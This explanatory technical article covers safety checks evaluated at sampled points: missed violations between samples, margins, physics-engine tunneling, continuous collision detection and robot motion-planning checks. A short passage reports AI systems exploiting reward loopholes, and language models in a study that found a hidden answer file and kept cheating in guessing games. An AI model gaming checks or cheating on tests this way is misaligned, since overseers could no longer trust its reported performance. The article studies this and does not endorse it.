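# Safety checks at sampled points: what they miss between samples, and how optimizers exploit it

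## How can a check pass at every sample and still miss a violation?

Many safety rules apply to things that change continuously. A robot arm should stay clear of a glass panel during its whole movement, and a factory should keep its emissions under a limit all year. The tests of such rules are usually *sampled checks*, which evaluate a rule at finitely many times, positions or inputs, although the rule covers all of them. For example, a computer evaluates the arm's position at a list of moments, and an air monitor runs on certain days. The check never tests the *gap* between neighbouring sample points, so behaviour there can break the rule even when every test passes. Engineers who plan motion by computer call this inter-sample constraint violation. *A Fast Convergent Algorithm for Solving Non-convex Partially-Decoupled Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2026) uses that term and warns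 that such violations can be large enough to cause failures in safety-critical systems.

Picture a robot gripper that swings towards the glass, slows down and swings away again. Let h be the distance between gripper and glass, with a minus sign if the planned path goes into the glass. Any number like h, zero or more when the behaviour is safe and negative when it is not, is a *clearance function*. A planner tests h every tenth of a second:

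| Time (s) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance h (mm) | 42 | 2 | −3 | 2 | 42 |
| Tested? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The curve is a parabola that reaches its lowest point, 3 mm inside the glass, at 0.15 seconds. All four tested values are positive, so the motion passes. It would also pass every rerun, because each one tests the same four instants.

The horizontal axis can be something other than time. For fixed speed cameras, it is position along the road, h is the speed limit minus the driver's speed, and the gap is the stretch between one camera and the next. *FACTO* (2026), a planner for robot arms, tests joint limits at a small set of points along the arm's path. The axis can also be a range of inputs. Someone testing a program that recommends a drug dose from body weight might try 50, 60 and 70 kg. There h is the largest safe dose minus the recommended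 one, and the test would miss an unsafe dose at 64 kg. Physics engines, which compute motion in time steps, have the same problem when a fast object passes through a wall between steps, which programmers call tunneling.

Published guarantees differ in whether they cover the gaps between samples. *Hierarchical Trajectory Planning of Floating-Base Multi-Link Robot for Maneuvering in Confined Environments* (2026) requires collision avoidance along the entire trajectory, but approximates that requirement from samples. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) defines "practical safety" in terms of the state at the sample times, and contrasts this with the usual definition, which also requires the system to stay in the safe set between them.

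### How much margin covers a gap

One repair is to require h to exceed zero by a *margin* at every sample. The size of the margin depends on how fast h can change.

Suppose h changes by at most L metres per second. Mathematicians call such an L a Lipschitz constant. Take two neighbouring samples D seconds apart, with values h₀ and h₁, and look at the moment s seconds after the earlier one. In s seconds h can fall by no more than Ls, so h ≥ h₀ − Ls. Counting back from the later sample gives h ≥ h₁ − L(D − s). Add the two inequalities, divide by two, and s drops out:

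h ≥ (h₀ + h₁ − LD) / 2

Gokcesu and Gokcesu (2021), in *Regret Analysis of Global Optimization in Univariate Functions with Lipschitz Derivatives*, prove the same bound for a different purpose, finding the minimum of a function from few evaluations. If h₀ and h₁ are both at least LD/2, the right-hand side is at least zero and the whole gap is safe. With L = 2 m/s and D = 0.1 s, this speed margin is 0.1 m. A smaller margin would not be enough for every such h, because h could fall at 2 m/s for half the gap, a drop of 0.1 m, and then climb at 2 m/s. The formula does allow a sample below the margin if its neighbours are high enough. For example, a sample at 0.05 m is acceptable if the samples on both sides are at 0.15 m or more.

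A real gripper has mass and cannot trace a sharp V. Suppose the second derivative of h, its acceleration, never exceeds M. Let ℓ be the straight line joining the two sampled values, and define

g(s) = h(s) − ℓ(s) + M·s(D − s)/2

At both samples g is zero. Its second derivative is that of h minus M, which is never positive, so g is concave and cannot fall below zero between the samples. So h falls below the straight line by at most M·s(D − s)/2. This bound is largest halfway across the gap, where it equals MD²/8, so a clearance of MD²/8 at every sample is enough to rule out a violation between them. With M = 4 m/s² and D = 0.1 s, this curvature margin is 5 mm, a twentieth of the speed margin. The gripper in the table has an acceleration of exactly 4 m/s², and its clearance falls by the full 5 mm, from 2 mm to −3 mm. A check that required 5 mm at each sample would have rejected it.

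*Adaptive Node Distribution via Probability Density Functions for Birkhoff Pseudospectral Trajectory Optimisation* (Yasintus and Wu, 2026) shows the same sag on a much larger scale. In its simulation, an optimizer computed a low-fuel path for a spacecraft that had to stay at least 300 km from a piece of debris. (Real keep-out zones are a few kilometres; the paper uses a large one to make the encounter clear-cut.) The optimizer enforced the distance at 50 *nodes*, the instants at which it applies its constraints. The path satisfied the rule at every node but came 49.80 km too close between two of them. The nodes were about 50 seconds apart on average, and a spacecraft moving at 7.5 km/s covers about 375 km in that time.

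Yasintus and Wu also derive an approximate size for the intrusion, v²·sep²/(2ρ), where v is the relative speed, ρ is the keep-out distance and sep is the time between the closest approach and the nearest node. The second derivative of the distance at the closest approach, M, is roughly v²/ρ. If the closest approach falls midway between two nodes spaced D apart in time, sep is D/2 and the formula becomes MD²/8.

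### What the margin requires and what it costs

Both margins fail if the L or M behind them is too small, and a safe value cannot be determined from the samples alone. For example, h(t) = cos(2πt/D) equals 1 at every sample and −1 halfway between samples, so an estimate of L from the sampled values would be 0. Even polynomials can have this problem. *Extremal polynomials on the n-grid* (2023) studies polynomials that stay between −1 and 1 at n equally spaced points. If the degree can grow in proportion to n, such a polynomial can become exponentially large between the points. A polynomial of degree n can be zero at all n points and nonzero everywhere else.

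The bound has to come from other knowledge, such as the top speed of a motor. When that knowledge is poor, people choose a high bound to be safe. *Derivative-Free Global Optimization Algorithms* (2019) notes that users of one classic search method usually set the Lipschitz constant L very high to be sure that it holds, which makes the margin wide. If the gripper bounces off something or reverses abruptly, the curvature margin no longer applies, because h has a corner and no finite M exists. The speed margin still applies.

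Without a margin, a sampled check never rejects safe behaviour, but it accepts some unsafe behaviour. Adding a valid margin makes it a *conservative check*, which never accepts unsafe behaviour but may reject some that is safe.

A looser bound rules out more safe behaviour. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, compared several valid conditions for a simulated vehicle whose controller updates its commands at fixed time steps. For each condition, they calculated the width of the strip of safe ground beside an obstacle that the vehicle might be unable to enter. At a step of 0.1, one condition gave a strip at least 0.54 units wide, while another, which used a bound on the second derivative of h, gave 0.013. An older condition gave 10⁴², which forbids everything. With a second obstacle added to leave a corridor 0.3 units wide, the vehicle drove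 through under the second-derivative condition but stopped under the best of the others.

### Why finer sampling does not finish the job

Halving the sample spacing D halves the speed margin and quarters the curvature margin. For the gripper, testing every hundredth of a second reduces them to 10 mm and 0.05 mm. These smaller margins are useful, but a tester can't calculate them without L or M. Halving the spacing makes the cosine above fail the check, but a cosine of twice the frequency still passes at every sample.

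Finer sampling also takes more computation, particularly with several inputs. A grid ten times finer in each of four inputs has 10,000 times as many points. Adding samples doesn't always help, either. When Yasintus and Wu raised the number of nodes from 50 to 80, the intrusion shrank to 2.72 km, while the computing time rose from 6.8 to 113.3 seconds. Raising it to 85 shifted all the nodes, leaving the nearest one 7.94 seconds from the closest approach instead of 3.44. By their formula, that alone makes the intrusion about five times larger. With 81 nodes, one fell within two seconds of the closest approach and the path stayed far enough away, but the solver had not reached an optimum after 10,000 iterations.

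The placement of samples can matter more than their number. Yasintus and Wu reduced the intrusion to 0.70 km with 50 nodes by clustering them around the moment of peak thrust. *FACTO* likewise adds test points near possible violations. This works well in practice, but without a bound on h it doesn't prove that the remaining gaps between samples are free of violations.

### Chance and optimization

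How dangerous a gap between samples is depends on what produces the behaviour. Wind pushes a buoy in and out of a shipping lane regardless of when the coastguard records its position. In a passive system like this, a violation is missed only by chance. If a violation lasts w seconds and samples are D seconds apart, the samples miss it with probability 1 − w/D, provided that w is shorter than D and the timing is random. The gripper's path is inside the glass for about 77 milliseconds, so samples 100 milliseconds apart with a random starting time would miss it 23% of the time. The probability that five independent tries would all miss it is less than one in a thousand.

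That arithmetic does not hold for an optimizer, which compares many candidate behaviours and keeps the best-scoring one that passes the check. A path that cuts the corner between two nodes uses less fuel than one that goes all the way round the debris, and it still passes, so the optimizer moves towards it. A violation is then unavoidable whenever the closest approach to the debris falls between two nodes that are both exactly at the limit.

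The spacecraft figures show the same pattern, though they exaggerate the fuel saving. The plan that intruded by 49.80 km needed a total velocity change (the usual measure of fuel use) of 1.793 km/s, compared with 5.950 km/s for the plan with crowded nodes. Yasintus and Wu interpret the difference as the extra fuel needed to actually obey the rule. But they also trace a late burst of thrust in the plan with crowded nodes to its sparse nodes near the end of the flight, so part of the extra velocity change has nothing to do with the debris.

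Systems that learn by trial and error are optimizers too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. Several had found loopholes in their rewards or broken limits that the developers thought secure. The collection includes only cases chosen for being surprising, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Incidental, reinforced and knowing exploitation

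An optimizer can end up in a gap between samples without representing the gap. Exploitation is *incidental* when it is a by-product of optimizing something else. For example, a tenant runs a noisy washing machine at three in the morning because electricity is cheapest then. The landlord's noise meter runs only by day, but the tenant has never heard of it. The spacecraft optimizer's exploitation is also incidental, because its equations contain the nodes and the fuel but do not mark the time between nodes as untested.

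Exploitation is *reinforced* when a system is rewarded for something it did by accident and then repeats it. An electric fence for livestock delivers roughly one pulse a second, and each pulse lasts less than a thousandth of a second. A goat that happens to bolt through between two pulses gets fresh grass and no shock, so it bolts again the next day, even if it has no idea what a pulse is.

To exploit a gap *knowingly* is to choose it with some representation that the check is unreliable there. Drivers do this at speed cameras. De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues (*Behavioural effects of fixed speed cameras on motorways*, 2014) measured speeds at five points around each of two cameras in Flanders, from 3 km before to 3.8 km after. Average speed fell by 6.4 km/h at the cameras and hardly at all further away, because drivers braked abruptly just before the camera and sped up again after it.

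Moving the sample points is one way to distinguish these cases. A driver who hears that the camera has moved brakes at the new spot on the next trip. The goat keeps bolting as before until shocks teach it otherwise, and the tenant changes nothing. The test isn't conclusive, because a trajectory optimizer that starts from scratch on shifted nodes will also produce a path through the new gap, even though it has no understanding of the check.

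Air monitoring in the United States shows how hard it is to tell deliberate evasion from other causes in real data. Some monitors run only one day in three or one day in six, on a published schedule. *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), by the Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General, used satellite-based estimates to compare pollution on days when monitors were on and off. Near monitors that ran one day in three, fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on the off days. The office stressed that this did not establish malice at any particular site.

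*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) provides stronger evidence that polluters respond to the check itself. Under the one-in-six schedule, air was worse on unmonitored days, mainly in places at risk of breaking the limit, and cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days. According to the Inspector General's summary of the study, when an agency retired a monitor, the extra pollution on what would have been its off days disappeared, which chance cannot explain. The warnings suggest that someone in local government knew the schedule, but they don't show whether any particular factory did.

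The same ambiguity arises with AI agents. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) had language models play ten word-guessing games in a row, with memory of the earlier ones, and hid a file containing the answer where the models could find it. Often a model played several games before it opened the file. After that, it was almost certain to cheat again. This could happen because success reinforced the cheating, or because the model understood what the file was as soon as it found it.

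## Why do fast objects pass through walls in physics engines, and what stops them?

A physics engine is the part of a game or simulator that computes how objects move and collide. Its time steps are short. The default in the open-source engine Rapier, for example, is 1/60 of a second, according to Rapier's *integration parameters*. In each step, a basic engine does the following:

1. It tests which objects overlap at their current positions.
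2. It computes the forces on each object, including contact forces between overlapping objects, and updates the velocities.
3. It moves every object at its new velocity for the whole step.

The engine does not test for contact during the third stage. MuJoCo, a simulator popular in robotics research, likewise computes accelerations at a single instant and then carries the motion forward over the whole time step. ArtiSynth, a biomechanics simulator, ignores velocity when it tests for collisions. Its manual warns in *Contact and Collision* that sufficiently fast or thin objects can therefore tunnel, passing completely through each other within a step.

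### How fast is too fast?

Suppose a ball of radius r flies straight at a wall of thickness w with speed v. The ball overlaps the wall while its centre travels from r in front of the near face to r behind the far face, a distance of w + 2r. In a time step of length D, the ball moves vD. If vD is at most w + 2r, at least one step must end with the centre inside that stretch, and the engine registers a hit. If vD is larger, the ball can jump over the stretch.

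At 60 m/s and 60 steps a second, a ball moves 1 m per step. If the ball has a radius of 0.05 m and the wall is 0.1 m thick, they overlap only while the ball's center is within a 0.2 m stretch. An engine that checks for overlap only at each step will miss the hit 80% of the time if the ball's arrival is randomly timed relative to the steps.

A player who controls the launch can choose a starting point that gets the ball through the wall. Suppose the wall's faces are 5.0 m and 5.1 m from the origin and the ball moves 1 m per step. A ball launched from 0 m is at 5 m after five steps, and the engine registers a hit. A ball launched from 0.5 m is at 4.5 m after four steps and 5.5 m after five, so it passes through. In a deterministic engine, the same launch will work every time, and a trained agent could exploit this too.

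Even when the engine detects a hit, the ball may still pass through the wall. Many engines push overlapping objects apart by the shortest route, which leads out of the far side if the ball's centre is already past the middle of the wall. This happens in half of the hits here, so the wall turns back only 10% of randomly timed balls. To turn back all of them, vD must be at most half of w + 2r.

### Thicker walls and smaller steps

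In *Continuous Collision*, Erin Catto, who wrote the two-dimensional engine Box2D and worked on the physics of the game Diablo 3, describes how game developers deal with the problem. One easy fix is to make the floor thicker and limit how fast objects can move. In the example, a limit of 12 m/s would guarantee that the engine registers a hit, and a limit of 6 m/s would guarantee that it pushes the ball back out the near side.

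Thickening a wall adds a margin. The speed margin LD/2 is 0.5 m here, and padding each face by that much would catch even a tiny pellet flying at a sheet of paper, but it would also take a metre of space out of the room. Floors are easier to thicken because nobody needs the space underneath. Newton, an open-source engine for training robots, offers an infinite ground plane. According to Newton's *Collisions*, for objects made of triangles, the engine generates a contact for every corner below the plane, so an object can't jump past the floor.

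Smaller steps also help. Newton's introductory example divides each 1/60 of a second into ten substeps and tests for collisions in every one. The ball would then move 0.1 m per substep, just short enough for this wall to push it back. At the same speed, a pellet of radius 2 mm and a sheet 2 mm thick would need 10,000 steps a second just to detect a collision. With smaller steps, the engine also has to repeat the work more often for everything in the scene, including stationary crates.

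### Sweeping a shape along its path

*Continuous collision detection* checks for contact throughout the motion between two time steps. The calculation is short for a ball moving in a straight line. When the ball is at 4.5 m, its surface is 0.45 m from the wall, so at 60 m/s it reaches the wall after 7.5 milliseconds, 45% of the way through the step. The engine can detect this impact even though the ball isn't touching the wall at the start or end of the step.

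Other shapes are harder. For the game Tomb Raider: Legend, Catto estimated impacts with ray casts, which test lines instead of whole shapes. This worked well for circles but not for long, thin objects, so Catto had to limit how elongated objects could be. The game engine Unity has a mode that sweeps the whole shape along its current velocity but ignores rotation. Unity's *Continuous collision detection (CCD)* gives the example of a pinball flipper, which turns around a fixed point. The sweep has no linear motion to follow, so the flipper can swing through the ball.

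The time of impact is easy to calculate when an object moves without rotating, because every point on it moves in the same direction at the same speed. Its distance to a flat wall changes at a constant rate, so dividing the distance by that rate gives the time of impact. When an object rotates, each point follows its own arc at its own speed, and a corner can enter a wall and leave it within one step. The equation for the time of impact then contains sines and cosines and can have several solutions.

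For example, suppose a 1 m rod pivots at one end and turns 60° in a step. If its tip is equally far from a wall at the start and end of the step, it comes 13 cm closer in the middle, because 1 − cos 30° is about 0.13. Sweeping the tip in a straight line between its two positions would miss anything in those 13 cm.

### Finding the time of impact

A method called conservative advancement can handle rotation. It repeats a short calculation:

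1. Measure the shortest distance d between the two objects.
2. Compute L = c + |ω₁|r₁ + |ω₂|r₂. Here c is the speed at which the objects' centres approach each other along the line of shortest distance, ω₁ and ω₂ are the rates of rotation, and r₁ and r₂ are the distances from each centre to the farthest point of its object.
3. Advance both objects by the time d/L and measure again.
4. Stop when d is within a small tolerance, which counts as contact, or when the step ends.

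L is an upper bound on how fast the objects can close the distance d between them, so they can't meet before a time d/L has passed. The engine still checks only at sampled times, but each is close enough to the last that no collision can happen between them. Catto adds that the engine must compute the rotation accurately, or the objects may overshoot and overlap.

The method can be very slow when two objects are close but hardly approaching. In Catto's example, a triangle rotates about one corner just above the ground while another corner swings down. During the swing, the distance d stays tiny, but L depends on the fast-moving corner. If d is 1 mm and L is 10 m/s, each advance covers a tenth of a millisecond, so a step of 1/60 of a second takes up to 167 advances. Halving d doubles that number. Catto found many cases that needed hundreds of iterations.

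Catto developed a faster method, bilateral advancement, which starts from the end of the step. It places a plane between the two objects and finds the point that has gone furthest through the plane by the end. That point started in front of the plane, so it must have crossed during the step. Halving the interval ten times narrows the crossing time to about a thousandth of the step, and the algorithm mixes these halvings with a second technique that is often faster. It then moves the objects to the crossing time and, if they aren't touching yet, repeats the process with a new plane.

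The algorithm reports no impact if no point is behind the plane at the end of the step, so it misses a corner that rotates into the other object and out again within the step. The clearance is positive at both ends of the step and negative in between, as with the robot gripper that dipped into the glass. Catto calls these "glancing collisions" and accepts them, because the algorithm's main purpose in Catto's games is to keep objects from falling out of the world and, in Catto's experience, nobody notices the glancing ones.

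### What to do after the impact

Once the engine has computed the time of impact, it can move the object to its position at that time and leave it there until the next step. DigitalRune's *Continuous Collision Detection* calls this motion clamping. The ball from the example would lose the remaining 55% of its step, about half a metre of travel. DigitalRune considers this acceptable for bullets, where detecting the hit matters more than the lost distance, but Catto notes that it can cause a visible hitch.

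The alternative is sub-stepping, in which the engine moves the object to the impact, computes the bounce, and simulates the rest of the step with a new test. This removes the hitch, but the engine must repeat the process for every further impact. According to Unity, the amount of computation rises quickly when many fast objects are close together.

Some engines save time by running only one continuous test per step. In the multiplayer engine Quantum, an object that has collided moves through the rest of its step without another continuous test, so a ball that bounces off one wall could tunnel through a second in the same step. Photon Engine's *Continuous Collision Detection (CCD)* describes this risk for extremely fast objects in dense surroundings.

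### Speculative contacts

Engines can also limit an object's speed before it collides. At the start of a step, the engine enlarges the box around each object to cover its expected motion, including rotation, and checks for other objects inside the box. For each possible contact at distance d, it limits the closing speed to d/D, where D is the duration of the step. If the ball is 0.4 m from the wall and the step lasts 1/60 s, the limit is 24 m/s, and the ball reaches the surface at the end of the step.

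These *speculative contacts* detect the pinball flipper's collisions, and Unity says they generally take less computation than sweeping. The Unity 6.6 manual still includes them. But a ball that the engine has already slowed has no speed left to bounce, so the engine must handle bouncing separately.

A more awkward problem is the *ghost collision*, in which an object reacts to something it would never have hit. The engine finds the closest points between two objects at the start of the step and treats the contact there as a flat barrier. If a ball is about to fly just past the edge of a table, the barrier can extend beyond the table and deflect it. In Unity's example, a ball rolling across a row of boxes jumps into the air because the engine treats the next box as a ramp. One remedy, described in *How does Havok deal with ghost collisions with speculative contacts?*, is to sweep the object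 along its predicted path first and use the surface direction where the sweep ends. But if the object hits something, it leaves that path, and the other predictions may be wrong.

Speculative contacts can also miss real collisions. In an example from Unity, a spinning stick hits a ball during the step and knocks it out of the ball's enlarged box. The engine has already finished looking for contacts, so the ball can pass through a wall just outside the box.

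### Why most objects go without it

In many engines, developers have to enable continuous detection for individual objects. According to Photon Engine, Quantum requires them to enable it both for the whole simulation and for each object because it affects performance. Even then, Quantum applies the test only above certain speeds. CryEngine sweeps only objects that move "fast enough", according to its *In Depth Simulation Description*.

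Continuous detection would make little difference for most objects. A stack of crates barely moves in a time step, and Catto points out that players may never notice two pieces of flying debris passing through each other. Players do notice when a body falls out of the world or gets stuck in a wall. Diablo 3 therefore used continuous detection between moving objects and fixed scenery, but not between two moving objects.

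Enabling the option doesn't guarantee a fix either. The *Troubleshooting physics issues* page in the manual for Godot, another game engine, says only that it "can sometimes" solve the problem.

### Collisions lost to rounding

So far the missed collisions have come from shortcuts in the method. Rounding can lose them even when the method is mathematically correct.

Engines often represent surfaces as meshes of triangles. If each corner moves in a straight line during a step, the first contact between two meshes happens when a corner hits a triangle or an edge hits another edge. Both cases involve four points. A popular technique solves a cubic equation to find the times when the four points lie in one plane, then tests whether the objects touch at those times.

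The solutions are usually irrational numbers, which a computer has to round. If a corner hits the seam between two triangles, a tiny rounding error in each triangle's test can put the computed point just outside that triangle. The program then detects no collision, and the corner passes through a surface that has no hole.

Wang, Ferguson and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Benchmark and an Inclusion-Based Algorithm for Continuous Collision Detection*, measured how often existing programs fail. They took about 18 million corner–triangle pairs and 41 million edge–edge pairs from four simulations, including a twisting mat and a golf ball hitting a wall. They added more than 27,000 other pairs, many designed to be difficult, such as edges moving in the same plane. They found the correct answers by solving the equations symbolically, which took several seconds per pair. The table shows results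 for some of the methods on the simulation pairs.

| Method | Missed collisions | False alarms | Average time, corner–triangle / edge–edge (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point root finder | 7,501 | 0 | 7.53 / 0.23 |
| TightCCD | 0 | 177,915 | 0.24 / 0.23 |
| Root parity, exact arithmetic | 7 | 0 | 1,085 / 1,469 |
| Interval method from 1992 | 0 | 73 | 116 / 216 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 0 | 19 | 0.74 / 0.78 |

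The floating-point root finder, which is popular in simulation software, missed a collision in about one in 8,000 pairs. It must have missed a larger share of the real collisions, because many of the pairs never touch. Users must also adjust its numerical tolerance to the speed and size of their objects, and the version that Wang and colleagues tested doesn't handle parallel edges.

The root parity method failed for a different reason, which exact arithmetic can't fix. It determines only whether the number of contact times is odd or even. An object that enters and leaves within the step produces two contact times, which the method can't distinguish from none.

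Wang and colleagues' own method is a faster version of the interval method. For a corner and a triangle, let F(t, u, v) be the vector from a point on the triangle to the corner, where t is the time and u and v specify the point on the triangle. The two touch if F is zero for some combination of t, u and v. The program searches for one as follows:

1. Take the block of all possible values of t, u and v, and compute F at its eight corners.
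2. Draw the smallest box around the eight results, with sides parallel to the axes. F is linear in each variable separately, so its values for the whole block lie inside this box.
3. If the box doesn't contain zero, discard the block. For instance, if all eight vectors point upwards, so does every other vector in the block, and no contact is possible there.
4. Otherwise, split the block in two and repeat, until the remaining boxes are smaller than a chosen tolerance, by default one millionth.

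If a block remains at the end, the program reports a collision at the earliest time in that block. It discards a stretch of time only when a bound rules out a collision throughout that stretch, so it can't miss a collision between the values it computed.

The program handles rounding in the same way. Wang and colleagues calculated a bound on the rounding error in F, which is less than 10⁻¹⁴ when no coordinate of F exceeds 1. The program treats any result closer to zero than this bound as a possible zero. The check is therefore conservative, meaning that rounding can cause a false alarm but never a missed collision. On average, the program took about three times as long as the fastest method that misses collisions.

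The guarantee holds only for corners that move in straight lines. When an object rotates, its corners follow arcs. The method replaces each arc with a straight line, so it could miss a contact in the space between the two.

### Keeping every step free of intersections

Many simulators can recover from a missed collision by pushing the objects apart. *Incremental Potential Contact* (Li, Ferguson et al., 2020) instead presents a method for deformable objects that keeps their surfaces from ever intersecting.

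The method treats each time step as an optimization problem. The new positions are those that minimize an energy, which accounts for the objects' inertia and how much they are stretched or squashed. For each pair of surface elements at distance d, the method adds a *barrier* to this energy:

b(d) = −(d − d̂)² ln(d/d̂) if 0 < d < d̂, and b(d) = 0 if d ≥ d̂

The user chooses d̂, the distance at which objects begin to repel each other. As the distance d between them approaches zero, the barrier rises to infinity. If d̂ is 1 mm, the repulsion at 0.001 mm is about 850 times as strong as at 0.5 mm. Pairs further apart than d̂ contribute nothing, so the program can ignore them without changing the result.

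An optimizer can jump over an infinitely high barrier because it computes the energy only at the positions it tries. The distance d has no sign, so a ball 5 mm behind a thin sheet has the same barrier energy as a ball 5 mm in front of it, which is zero if d̂ is 1 mm. If the ball is moving towards the sheet, the position behind the sheet may well have the lower total energy.

Li and colleagues therefore put continuous collision detection inside the optimizer:

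1. Start from positions without any intersections.
2. Compute a direction in which to move all the mesh corners so that the energy falls.
3. Use continuous collision detection to find how far they can go in that direction before anything touches, and limit the move accordingly.
4. If the energy hasn't fallen, halve the move until it does.
5. Repeat from the new positions until the moves become negligible.

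Joined together, these moves form a continuous path from the old positions to the new ones, with no intersection anywhere along it. An object on one side of a sheet therefore can't end up on the other. (The path is the optimizer's route to the answer, which can differ from the straight line between the old and new positions.)

This works at any object speed and step length. Li and colleagues used steps of up to two seconds, meshes of up to 2.3 million elements and up to 498,000 contacts at once.

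All of this depends on the collision detection in the third stage. Wang and colleagues show a simulation in which it misses one collision. The simulation can't recover, and the objects stick together until it fails. Li and colleagues had used the floating-point root finder, with a setting that keeps objects a small distance apart. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with their own method in a simulation of a falling figurine, the running time fell from 102 seconds to between 63 and 68. *Simulation Methods for Multiphysics Phenomena in Visual Computing* (2026) reports that Incremental Potential Contact has since become popular in computer graphics.

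### Simulators for robot learning

Robots that learn in simulation need a lot of simulated experience, so speed matters more than it does for a single animation. ZeMa, a simulator for robots that handle soft objects, nevertheless uses Incremental Potential Contact. *Intersection-free Robot Manipulation with Soft-Rigid Coupled Incremental Potential Contact* describes ZeMa as putting physical accuracy first while aiming to run fast enough for reinforcement learning.

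Newton runs on graphics processors, which cuts some simulations from days to minutes, according to NVIDIA's *Newton Physics*. Newton's documentation shows how to copy one training environment into 1,024 separate worlds, and any extra collision test then runs in all of them. For scenes with complicated shapes, the documentation suggests testing for collisions once per frame instead of in every substep.

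To reduce tunneling, Newton generates contacts slightly before objects touch. The default distance is 0.1 m for each object, or 0.2 m for a pair, according to Newton's 2026 documentation. This doubles the stretch in which the engine would detect the ball, from 0.2 m to 0.4 m. With one test per frame, the ball still moves 1 m between tests, so with random timing the engine would miss it 60% of the time.

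In April 2026, the developer nvtw drafted an optional extension for fast objects (*Add support for speculative contacts*, 2026). It increases the detection distance by the objects' relative speed multiplied by the time between tests, up to a maximum that the user sets. Very fast objects can still pass through walls if this maximum is too low. If it were 0.5 m, the engine would register the ball over a stretch of 0.9 m, and a ball moving 1 m between tests could still pass through the wall one time in ten.

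## How do robot planners check the motion between two poses?

The joint angles of a six-joint robot arm together determine where every part of the arm is. Roboticists treat each pose of the arm as a point in a six-dimensional *configuration space*, with the six angles as its coordinates. A movement is a curve through this space. At some points the arm would hit a shelf, the table or itself. A motion planner looks for a curve from the start pose to the goal pose that avoids all of these points.

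Mapping the forbidden points in six dimensions would take far too long, so many planners pick poses at random and join them by short motions. The method that Kavraki, Svestka and colleagues (1996), in *Probabilistic Roadmaps for Path Planning in High-Dimensional Configuration Spaces*, introduced builds a network of collision-free poses and then searches it for a route. This method goes by the initials PRM. Another kind of planner, the rapidly-exploring random tree or RRT, grows a branching tree of motions out from the start. A popular version, RRT-Connect, grows a second tree from the goal and repeats these steps:

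1. Pick a random pose.
2. Find the nearest pose in one of the trees.
3. Plan a short motion from there towards the random pose.
4. Test the motion for collisions, and add it to the tree if it passes.
5. Try to reach the other tree with more short motions, testing each one.

The path is complete when the trees meet. A planner may test thousands of motions to find one path, and these tests take up most of its computing time.

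### Testing at fixed steps

Planners usually check a motion by sampling it. They divide the straight line between two poses into equal steps, compute where the robot would be at each one and look for overlaps. The planning library OMPL does this by default. OMPL's *State Validity Checking* warns that if the steps are too large, invalid poses may "escape undetected", and recommends a continuous test where one is available.

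Users of OMPL set the step as a fraction of the largest distance in the configuration space. *OMPL Planner*, a tutorial for the robot software MoveIt, uses 0.01 as an example. Even a fraction this small can leave large gaps between tests. Suppose an arm has six joints that each turn through 5 radians, and the planner measures distance by adding up the changes in the joint angles. The largest distance is then 30 radians, and 1% of it is 0.3 radians. If the arm is 1 m long and only the shoulder turns, the hand moves 30 cm between tests.

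Even a step of 0.05 radians, less than three degrees, moves the hand 5 cm. If a fingertip 2 cm wide crosses a rod 1 cm thick, the two overlap for only 3 cm of the fingertip's travel. Samples 5 cm apart miss the rod 40% of the time if their position relative to it is random. In the same step, a point on the arm 10 cm from the shoulder moves just 5 mm, so a step fine enough for the hand is needlessly fine for the upper arm. Moving the real arm more slowly doesn't help, because the samples are spaced along the path, not in time.

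One way to choose the step is to calculate it from the known sizes of the obstacles and the distances between them. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) does this to find a step small enough that the robot can't sweep over an obstacle unnoticed. One thin cable in the room would then force small steps everywhere. The robot's hand could still clip the corner of a box between two samples, because its path through the corner can be much shorter than the box is wide.

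### Adjusting the step to the distance

Fabian Schwarzer, Mitul Saha and Jean-Claude Latombe developed a test that uses large steps in open space and small ones near obstacles. It needs two kinds of number: the distance from the robot to the obstacle at each end of the motion, d₀ and d₁, and an upper bound ℓ on how far any point of the robot travels in between. If

ℓ < d₀ + d₁

the whole motion is free of collisions. To see why, suppose that some point of the robot touched the obstacle on the way. It would have had to travel at least d₀ to get there and at least d₁ to reach its final position, which is more than ℓ allows. This is the speed margin again, with distance travelled in place of speed multiplied by time.

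To compute ℓ for an arm, the planner multiplies each joint's change in angle by the greatest possible distance from that joint to any part of the arm beyond it, then adds the results. For example, if the upper arm and forearm are each 50 cm long, and the shoulder turns 0.1 radians and the elbow 0.2, no point travels more than 0.1 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 20 cm.

Suppose the arm is 12 cm from a post at the start and 11 cm from it at the end. The sum is 23 cm, so the test accepts the motion without checking any pose in between. If the arm ends 4 cm from the post instead, the sum is only 16 cm and the test is inconclusive. It then splits the motion in half and measures the distance at the midpoint, say 7 cm. No point travels more than 10 cm in either half. The sums are 19 cm for the first half and 11 cm for the second, both more than 10 cm, so the test accepts both halves. If the arm had overlapped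 the post at the midpoint, the test would have reported a collision.

The check takes more work as the arm gets closer to a surface. If the arm stays 1 cm away for the whole 20 cm, each piece must be shorter than 2 cm, and repeated halving produces 16 pieces. At 1 mm it takes 128 pieces, and at a tenth of a millimetre 1,024. If the arm touches the surface, the test never accepts the piece that contains the contact, however many times the program halves it. The program therefore has to set a minimum distance and treat anything closer as a collision. It also needs a list of permitted contacts, such as between a gripper and the object it holds.

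The test's developers say on a Stanford web page that it compares favourably with checking at fixed steps of a suitable resolution, and that it never fails to detect a collision. In *Continuous Collision Checking*, Lamiraux (2019) describes a closely related test that relies on a distance and a bound on speed, as conservative advancement does in physics engines.

Finding a good value for ℓ can be hard. *Certifying Bimanual RRT Motion Plans in a Second* (Amice, Werner and Tedrake, 2023), which presents a rival method, argues that tests of this kind often handle only straight lines in configuration space, and that loose bounds make them reject safe motions in tight places. The second objection is weaker if the program can keep splitting the motion. A bound twice as large as necessary requires about twice as many pieces, but it still shrinks with every split, so any motion with some clearance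 eventually passes.

### Proofs that cover a whole motion

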